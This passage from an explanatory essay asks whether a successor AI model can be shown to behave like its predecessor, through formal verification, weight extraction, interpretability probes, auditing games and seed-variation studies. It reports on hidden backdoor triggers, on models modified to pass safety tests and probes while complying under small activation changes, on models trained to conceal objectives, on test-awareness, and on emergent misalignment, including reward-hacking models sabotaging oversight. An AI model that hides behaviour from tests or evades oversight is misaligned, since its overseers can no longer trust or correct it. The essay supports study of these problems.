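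On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this weaker equivalence and α,β-CROWN proved 18. But for three of the networks, both tools could prove only that the copy agrees with the original's classification when the original is more than 99.99999% confident.

Using the old network as the specification means nobody has to write down the right answers, but someone still has to describe the region of inputs. For images, researchers often choose all small changes to a particular picture, and Teuber and colleagues cite criticism that such a region doesn't necessarily correspond to anything meaningful. Nobody has a set of linear constraints that picks out "requests for help with a weapon" from all possible prompts. A proof that two chatbots have the same character would need such constraints and a formal definition of refusing.

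### Why no method is fast on every pair

Two theorems limit how well any such tool can perform. In 2021 Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance ε of each other on a region of inputs (ε-equivalence) is coNP-complete. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

A problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, a short hint lets a computer confirm it quickly. Deciding whether two networks differ by at least ε somewhere in a given region is such a problem. The hint is a list of which units are on, which leaves the computer only linear constraints to solve. (The 2021 proof used an input where the networks differ that much as the hint, and the 2024 paper notes that this step needs repair.) The problem is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer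 scientists believe that no such method exists. Showing that two networks never differ by that much in the region means showing that the answer is no, and this problem is coNP-complete.

Researchers prove that a problem is this hard by showing that a fast method for solving it would also quickly solve a problem already known to be hard. Both proofs start from the question of whether any input to a single network N satisfies a given list of linear constraints on N's input and output. This question is hard because ReLU units can encode logic puzzles. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of the statements a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for every clause in a puzzle and add up the results, and the total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

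For ε-equivalence, the 2021 proof compares N with a second network, which is N plus some extra units that measure how far the input is from satisfying the constraints. These units add at least ε to N's output if the input satisfies all the constraints, and less than ε otherwise. The two networks therefore fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when some input satisfies all the constraints, so a fast equivalence checker would also quickly answer the hard question of whether such an input exists. Like M*, the second network is an ordinary network with a detector attached, and it is hard to find out whether any input sets off the detector.

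The top-1 proof uses two networks that each choose between two answers. The first always scores answer 1 two points higher than answer 2, so it always chooses answer 1. The second calculates d, the largest amount by which the input breaks any constraint, which is negative only if the input satisfies them all with room to spare. It gives answer 1 the score d and answer 2 the score −d, so it chooses answer 2 exactly when the input solves the problem. The two networks therefore disagree only on those inputs.

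These theorems concern the worst case. Unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy, every method will be slow on some pairs of networks. Equivalence is still provable, because a tool with enough time can go through every on/off pattern. Some pairs are also easy to check. Two networks with identical weights, for example, need no search at all. A compressed copy that a developer made in good faith is nothing like the pairs in the proofs.

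Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that checking a single network is NP-complete even when it has four units per layer, so making networks narrower doesn't make the worst case easy. They concede that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verification tools behave on trained networks.

Still, someone who wants to hide a difference can use cryptography to create the worst case on purpose. So the theorems should worry a buyer who doesn't trust the seller, but not a developer who is checking their own compression.

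### How large the verified networks are

The aircraft networks have five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 600,000 times as many weights. The digit networks that Teuber and colleagues used in 2021 take 64-pixel images as input.

Tools that check one network at a time can handle larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered tools in that year's contest, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Earlier rounds included an image classifier with 138 million weights and some small vision transformers with fewer than 100,000 weights each. (Nearly all language models are transformers.) A typical problem is to determine whether any tiny change to a given image can alter its label.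 That is a much smaller question than whether two networks agree on every image, so these sizes overstate how large a pair of networks anyone can prove equivalent.

Transformers are harder for these methods than ReLU networks with the same number of weights. They multiply activations by one another and apply softmax inside every layer, so fixing which units are on does not reduce the rest to linear constraints. VeryDiff allows softmax only after the last layer. Bournez and colleagues extend their hardness results to most common smooth units, but leave open the case of softmax and attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Nobody has come close to proving that two commercial language models are equivalent over all prompts.

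### Models that run without a length limit

Bournez and colleagues also studied networks whose output repeatedly becomes their next input, as when a controller steers a vehicle step by step. They asked whether any starting point in one region ever leads into another. If the number of steps has a limit written as a row of tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, so that 31 digits can allow 10³⁰ steps, the problem belongs to a provably harder class. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

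They proved this by building a network with four units per layer that imitates any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can always tell whether such a machine will ever stop. The network stores the tape in base 4 numbers, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 011 becomes 0.133, and multiplying by 4 moves the tape along by one place.

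The theorem concerns one network, but it extends to the equivalence of two systems. Two systems can both run this network from the same starting point, with one always outputting 0 and the other outputting 0 until the imitated machine stops and 1 after that. They behave alike if and only if the machine never stops, so no procedure can decide in general whether two such systems are equivalent.

The undecidability proof needs numbers with unlimited digits, which real computers don't have. Four 64-bit numbers can take at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, or about 10⁷⁷. A network that stores its state in them must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough run would answer the question. Equivalence is therefore decidable in principle for an ordinary recurrent network on a real chip, but impractical to check.

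An agent that reads and writes files is closer to a Turing machine, at least if its storage is unlimited. Suppose two models respond alike to every prompt except one. Agents built on them will behave alike on a given job if that prompt never comes up, but no general method can determine whether it will. We can decide in principle whether the models respond alike to every prompt, because there are finitely many prompts. This stricter question is therefore easier in principle than whether the agents will behave alike on a given job.

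### Recovering a network from its answers

A tester who knows a network's architecture can sometimes work out the weights from its outputs. The simplest case is a function that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. With 784 inputs, there are 785 unknown numbers. A query with every input at zero gives the constant. A query with one input at 1 and the rest at zero gives that input's weight plus the constant, so 784 of these queries give all the weights. Because the tester knows the function has this form, the 785 queries determine its output everywhere, whereas the grid needed 10¹⁵⁶⁸ tests.

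A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight line through its input space, the output follows straight segments and bends wherever a unit turns on or off. A tester can find a bend by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If a first-layer unit causes the bend, the change in slope along each input is proportional to the unit's weight for that input. After finding all the first-layer units, the tester can subtract their effect and move on to the next layer.

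In 2020 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues used this approach to copy a network with 100,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With about 3 million queries, they produced a copy that matched the original on all inputs to within about 0.00000003. If a tester can do this for both networks, black-box access becomes as good as white-box access, and the tester can use the tools above.

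The approach requires very precise outputs and the freedom to choose any numbers as inputs. The detector in M* shows why the second condition matters. It turns on only if all 40 of its inputs are 1, so a user who can only type would have to guess the whole string. A tester who could choose any numbers could set the inputs for all 62 characters to 1 at every position and turn it on with a single query. A more careful builder could block that trick, but a straight line through unrestricted inputs would almost always cross the point where a first-layer detector turns on.

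This isn't possible with language models through an ordinary API, because users send tokens and usually get back randomly sampled ones. An API can still reveal some of the structure. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, using the token probabilities that OpenAI's API then returned.

The rest of the weights are much harder to recover. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. To recover arbitrary weights from sampled text, a tester would need roughly 8 billion tokens even if each carried the maximum, and no known method comes near that limit.

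## The case for evidence from inside the models

A common door lock has a row of pins, and it turns only when a key lifts every pin to the right height. With five pins and eight heights for each, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible keys. Trying 1,000 of them shows only what those 1,000 do, but a locksmith who takes the lock apart and measures the pins knows what every key will do, including keys that nobody has cut. In some locks, the pins have an extra cut so that a landlord's master key also works. Two locks can accept the same tenant's key and reject the same 1,000 others even though only one accepts the master key, and measuring the pins reveals that difference.

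People who want evidence from inside AI models argue that a test shows what a model did on some prompts, whereas knowing how it computes its responses helps predict what it will do on prompts nobody has tried. If a model refuses to help with weapons because part of it recognizes the purpose of a request, however the user words it, it should also refuse wordings that no tester thought of. If it refuses because it has memorized certain phrases, it probably won't. Tests that use only the memorized phrases can't tell these two models apart.

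In the simplest version of M*, no feasible set of prompts would reveal the string, but anyone who finds the detector unit can read the string off its 40 connections. Finding that unit among millions is hard, and a builder who expects a search can disguise the unit.

*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that developers mostly use methods that shape a model's outputs without examining how it produces them. A model may then behave acceptably while relying on unsafe or deceptive reasoning. The paper calls for interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute, to be a basic requirement of AI development. All three authors work at the company AryaXAI, and one helped create an explanation tool that the paper praises. The concern is also widespread among academics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,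 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers' understanding of how models work lags behind what the models can do, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

### Probes, directions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The researcher might run the model on 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and record the activations at one layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the request was harmful. If the probe also classifies new requests accurately, the activations contain information about harmfulness, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it responds.

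A probe for deception would support a claim of shared character only if it gave matching readings on both models wherever deception might benefit them, and if researchers showed that the activations it reads cause deception in both. Applying one probe to both models is also difficult if the developer trained the successor from new random weights, because the two models' activations don't correspond.

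A trait direction is a simpler measure. Researchers average a model's activations over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) over power-seeking responses and (1, 1) over the rest. The difference is (2, 0), so the direction for power-seeking runs along the first activation. If further training moves the model's average activations on some test prompts from (1.5, 1) to (2.1, 4), the model has moved 0.6 along the direction. The measure leaves out the larger change, of 3, in the second activation. An unchanged reading therefore supports shared character only if the direction captures everything in the model that produces the trait, and a changed reading is evidence against shared character only if nothing but the trait moves it.

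A circuit is a group of components that carry out some step of a model's computation. Researchers can use activation patching to check whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run the model on a request it refuses, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and on one it answers, such as one for a cake recipe. Then they rerun the cake request with one component's activations copied from the bomb run. If the model now refuses to give the recipe, that component carries a signal for refusal. Sengupta and colleagues value the method because it can prove a hypothesis about the model wrong.

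To show that two models refuse for the same reasons, researchers would have to find the refusal circuit in both and show by patching that it works the same way in each. They would also have to rule out anything else in either model that could override it. The last step is the hardest, because M* contains its detector as well as all of M's circuits, including the one for refusal. In 2025 Sengupta and colleagues conceded that researchers could not yet trace circuits in models with hundreds of billions of weights.

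### Training on rising shares of harmful advice

Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice also measured what changed inside the models. It used two open models. Qwen3.5-9B reasons step by step unless the user turns that off, and Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly. Kaplan trained versions of each on the same 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of subtly harmful answers. Each version then answered 180 questions about whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required, and Kaplan counted how often it declined.

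For the internal evidence, Kaplan used published code to find a power-seeking direction in each model. He then measured how far each version had moved along it on a separate set of prompts. The table gives the results for Qwen, all relative to a version trained only on correct advice. The internal shift is a percentage of the shift in the version trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Internal shift toward power-seeking | Fall in declining, reasoning on | Fall in declining, reasoning off |
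|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 49% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 71% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 94% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed an equivalence test against the correct-advice version with a margin of 5 points. The internal reading revealed a change that this default test missed, but Kaplan also found it by switching off the reasoning, after which the same weights declined 30 points less often. Anyone who can change that setting can run this second test without seeing the weights, though some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, don't have the setting. The hidden change matters less if nobody can use the model without reasoning, although an input that cuts the reasoning short might still expose it.

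The internal reading was also a poor guide to what the model would do in its default setting, with reasoning on. Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, before the model had answered, and warns against treating them as predictions of what a reasoning model will say. No user who left reasoning on got answers most of the way to those of the worst version, even though the reading was 71%.

The reading also changed without harmful training. After training on only correct advice, Qwen was no less likely to decline, but its power-seeking reading had shifted by roughly twice as much as the further shift that harmful answers produced. An evaluator who compared only the original model with this version would have raised a false alarm. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the reading by 16% of the full shift. On Llama, when 75% of the answers were harmful, the reading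 had reached 94% of its full shift, but the fall in declining was only 61% of its maximum. Kaplan describes both as near their full shift, which is fair for the reading but not for the answers.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. At 75% harmful, the model's rate of declining fell by 21 points without reasoning but by 5 with 256 tokens of it. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the fall from 23 points to 15, though Kaplan considers this effect less certain. The reasoning rarely favored power-seeking when the answer didn't, so the model does not seem to have been concealing a plan. Kaplan suggests either that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets the model's earlier safety training take effect again. These explanations predict different behavior in untried situations.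 Neither the readings nor the tests could settle which is right, but knowing the mechanism inside the model would have.

The study covers two small models, and nobody tried to hide any of the changes it examines. Kaplan names internal readings as one possible defense against a model that recognizes tests and behaves better during them, but did not test that case.

### Models that pass both the tests and the probe

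A probe can miss a difference that tests also miss. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, modified three small open models so that they kept refusing harmful requests in ordinary use but complied when someone added a particular set of numbers to their activations at one middle layer. The added numbers were only about 6% of the usual size of the activations. The training kept each modified model's responses close to the original's while pulling its activations toward those of an openly harmful version.

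The researchers then trained a probe on each original model to tell refusals from compliance, and applied it to the modified version. The probe separated refusals from compliance almost perfectly in both models and gave nearly the same scores. The researchers also tried to push the models into compliance in three ways. They searched for the most effective change to the activations without knowing the direction used in training, and they added a known harmful direction. They also trained the models further on harmful examples and recorded how soon the models complied with 80% of harmful requests. In each cell below, the original model comes first and the modified model second.

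| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with plain harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Complied after a search for the worst small change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Complied with the known direction added | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Harmful training steps needed | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

Random changes of the same size made the modified models comply at most 12% of the time, so the models were vulnerable to particular changes, not to disturbance in general. The probe was correct, because it was trained to recognize refusals and the modified models were refusing. Reading the activations during an ordinary response shows only what the model computed on that occasion, just as reading the response shows only what it wrote. To find out how easily the models would stop refusing, the researchers had to change something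 inside them.

A chatbot's users can't add numbers to its activations, so two models that differed only under that intervention would still be behaviorally equivalent. The difference would matter mainly for open models, whose weights anyone can alter, and for developers who plan to train a model further. In Llama, though, the difference also appeared with ordinary text. An attack that searches for a 20-token string to append to a request succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests to the modified model, compared with 16% for the original. Finding the string requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can type it.

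Jiang and colleagues say that their behavioral tests found no consistent sign of the modification. That is true across the three models, because standard jailbreak prompts worked more often on the modified Llama than on the original Llama, but less often on the modified Gemma than on the original Gemma. But a difference in either direction is enough to show that a particular model and its successor are not equivalent. The tests were therefore better at comparing models than at judging safety.

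The researchers built these models on purpose and call them an existence proof. They ran the same checks on four ordinary safety-trained models that companies or researchers had released, and found no large weakness of this kind. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push along the harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random push.

### Audits for planted objectives

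In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found the planted objective, which was to exploit errors in how the model was rewarded during training. The team that failed had only black-box access. However, the other three had the training data as well as the weights, and according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the internal tools that had worked in such games did so by helping auditors trace odd behavior back to the training data.

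Anthropic therefore tried a harder version without the training data. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor used a natural language autoencoder, made of two modified copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in full in a companion paper.

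Auditors with the tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it, even when they had other internal tools. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive auditors would otherwise miss, but much weaker support for relying on such an audit to clear a model, because auditors with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time.

Anthropic also used the tool to look for a model's unstated suspicions. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. In real conversations that users had agreed to share for training, the figure was below 1%. If the descriptions are accurate, good behavior in that test is weaker evidence about real use than it appears, and the responses alone would not have shown why.

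The descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic found some that contained made-up details about the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being a true account of what the activation does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

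AuditBench allows a broader comparison, because Sheshadri and colleagues had one automated auditor investigate the same 56 models with different sets of tools. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then to avoid admitting it. The auditor, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

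With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best sets of tools were all black-box, meaning they needed only the target's inputs and outputs. Each used a second model to generate many varied prompts. The target then continued plain text outside any conversation (58.0% success), wrote the user's next message (53.2%), or completed a reply whose opening words the auditor had chosen (51.6%). A commercial service may not allow these methods.

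Internal tools helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat. One tool, which pushed activations toward honesty, made the auditor worse overall because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

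How much each tool helped the auditor depended on the behavior. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many labeled features. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to users who were Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped the auditor find this, but having the audited model write the user's messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic.

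Behavioral tools did at least as well as internal ones in AuditBench, the largest comparison, but internal tools did better in Anthropic's game. Part of this difference may be due to the difficulty of the targets, since AuditBench's behaviors often appear in ordinary responses, whereas Anthropic's auditor had to find a single cause behind many habits. AuditBench also let its best black-box tools use a second model. On the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than about 2 points.

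Internal tools may be more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor than for auditing one on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 research by Julian Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after further training on a narrow topic. The agent identified the topic much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. But narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace, and the changes in a successor trained on a broad mixture of data would be harder to interpret. A successor trained from new random weights could not be compared in this way.

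### Predicting responses to changed prompts

If we can learn from a model's internals how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried, then someone who knows those internals should predict its responses to new prompts better than someone who has seen only its past responses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* They ran models on a large collection of real user prompts, looked for unexpected behavior, and edited the prompts to see what changed it.

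In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function could return. The function had parameters named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. For many such experiments, they asked another AI model to predict from the original conversation whether a particular edit would change the behavior. In some runs, this second model could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

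None of the three tools improved the predictions on either of two target models. This held for predictors from three companies, and it still held after Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but at other times they misled the predictor or left out what mattered, which offset the gains. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior being predicted, but rarely connected the two. Among edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behavior in only 0.6% of cases.

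This is a serious problem for the argument from the lock. A locksmith who knows how the pins stop the cylinder from turning can predict what an untried key will do, whereas these tools list what is active in a model without showing how it produces the response. The result doesn't refute the argument, since better tools might identify the causes, and the study excluded tools that intervene on the model. The researchers left those out because a predictor that can change the prompt or the activations could run the experiment itself. If a prompt takes little compute to run, running it is the better way to find out what a model will do. Internal evidence would be most valuable for prompts that testers can't find, such as the one containing M*'s string. The study includes no such prompts, because the researchers established every correct answer by running the edited prompt.

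## Whether models that pass the same tests differ elsewhere

A developer who replaces a chatbot in good faith has no reason to build M*. Its customers would still want to know how often ordinary training produces two models that match on the tests but differ on other inputs. Researchers have studied this by training the same model many times, changing only details that should not matter, and then testing the resulting models on unfamiliar inputs.

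### Changing only the random seed

Before training a model, developers usually set aside a random portion of their data as a test. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they are weak evidence of how the model will behave on inputs from elsewhere.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other respects. To detect this, they trained a model repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. After checking that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran stress tests to see whether the models behaved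 differently on inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter in practice.

In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. Some stress tests altered the ordinary test photographs, for example by pixelating them. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Each cell below gives the copies' average accuracy, then the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

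| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (held out) | 75.9%, 0.1 | 86.2%, 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7%, 2.4 | 55.5%, 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1%, 0.8 | 46.2%, 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0%, 0.7 | 51.5%, 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7%, 0.3 | 72.3%, 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9%, 0.2 | 52.0%, 0.5 |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the altered ones. The copies differed much less on two other stress tests, ObjectNet and the photographs with changed brightness, where most scored within a point of each other.

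Another case, closer to character, involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers adapt BERT to particular jobs by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower task. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each model rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. A model that ignores gender should, on average, rate the two pairs as equally similar.

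In many of the 100 models, the gap between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession in the United States, with a correlation of about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. A developer could have learned little about how strongly a model relied on stereotypes from its accuracy at rating similarity, because the rank correlation between the two was only 0.21. The random seed of the original training mattered as well as that of the fine-tuning. On a related task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models fine-tuned from the same original training run tended to have similar gender correlations. A successor that a company trains from new random weights may therefore differ in this respect.

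The researchers found similar variation among models that detect eye disease, when tested on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, and among models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients. They think their method understates the problem, because developers change much more than the random seed between versions.

### One hundred copies of BERT

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen found an even wider spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned one published set of BERT weights 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer. On held-out examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

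A model can do well on this task by answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on pairs where the shortcut fails. When the subject and object were swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would get 50%.

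These extremes come from a test designed to defeat shortcuts. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of its six main categories, and every copy scored at least 93% in each category where the shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers then concentrated on the sixth category because scores varied most there. Their result is good evidence that a standard test can miss a large difference in what models have learned about syntax, but it isn't an estimate of how much two copies differ on a typical new kind of sentence.

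### Why training doesn't settle the matter

Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Many different sets of weights can have almost the same loss, and when they do, the training data give no reason for training to end at one set rather than another.

A model with two weights is enough to show that models that pass the same tests can differ elsewhere. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that birds are usually photographed against natural backgrounds and cars against city ones. Let s be 1 if the shape in a photograph is a bird's and −1 if it is a car's, and let b be 1 for a natural background and −1 for a city. The model computes w₁s + w₂b and answers "bird" if the total is positive. Its target is 1 for birds and −1 for cars.

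If every bird in the training data is in the countryside and every car is in a city, s always equals b, and the output is (w₁ + w₂)s. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give zero loss. Each training step changes a weight according to how much that change would reduce the loss. Since s equals b, this is the same for both weights, so both change by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays constant.

Suppose one seed starts the weights at 0.3 and −0.3, and another starts them at −0.4 and 0.4. Training takes the first pair to 0.8 and 0.2 and the second to 0.1 and 0.9. Both models classify every held-out photograph correctly. For a bird on a city street, s is 1 and b is −1, so the output is w₁ − w₂, which is 0.6 for the first model and −0.8 for the second. The first model labels the photograph "bird" and the second labels it "car". The training data did not affect these answers, because they depend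 only on w₁ − w₂, which training left at its random starting value.

The same thing can happen in a model whose form is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model in which each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5) and when β = 0.15 and D = 20 (0.15 − 0.05). But in a city of a million people, the model predicts a peak of about 15,000 people infected at once with the first pair of values and about 300,000 with the second.

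Large networks have millions or billions of weights, which can be changed in many directions with little effect on the loss. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier finding that a path of nearly constant loss can often connect two separately trained networks. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on financial data, changing only the starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate but often relied on different facts about a person to make the same kind of decision. The researchers left out common techniques that restrain the weights because these might have reduced the variation, so networks trained in the usual way may differ less.

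Equally good solutions can also lie in separate low-loss regions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among McCoy's 100 copies, those that used the word-overlap shortcut fell into one such region and those that used syntax fell into another. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that there are many equally attractive solutions, and that the starting weights and the order of examples decide which one a model reaches.

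Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out scores can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data unless the developer makes further assumptions. They trained three models to answer questions about pictures, and all three gave the same answers on most of the data, although each relied on different parts of the picture. But they had added a penalty during training that forced the models to differ, so their experiment, like the skeptics' argument, doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such models.

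### Emergent misalignment

Language models now handle most of the sentences that defeated BERT, but recent models have shown hidden differences in character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

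Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each set of answers. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers didn't. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, which a test of car maintenance alone would not have revealed.

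A model can look aligned on one test and still be misaligned on others. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that let it cheat on real coding tasks. It showed no broad misalignment on their standard questions, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Kaplan describes a similar case from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding rewards became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

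In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made the largest attempt to replicate the original finding. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

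| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | not significant | not significant |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. Three became misaligned with one seed but not the other, which looks like underspecification because both runs used the same recipe. However, a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other doesn't establish that the two runs differ, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not report a direct test of the difference. With only two seeds per model, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.99 and 2.06 for Llama comes from measurement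 noise.

Two versions of a model from a single training run show this more clearly. With the second seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had, by the researchers' measure, fully learned to write insecure code by step 8 of about 40. Its completions were not significantly worse than the secure-code version's at that step, but were 4.42 points worse by the end of training. Someone who tested the step-8 and final versions only on the coding task would have found them equally good at it.

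### Models that resisted

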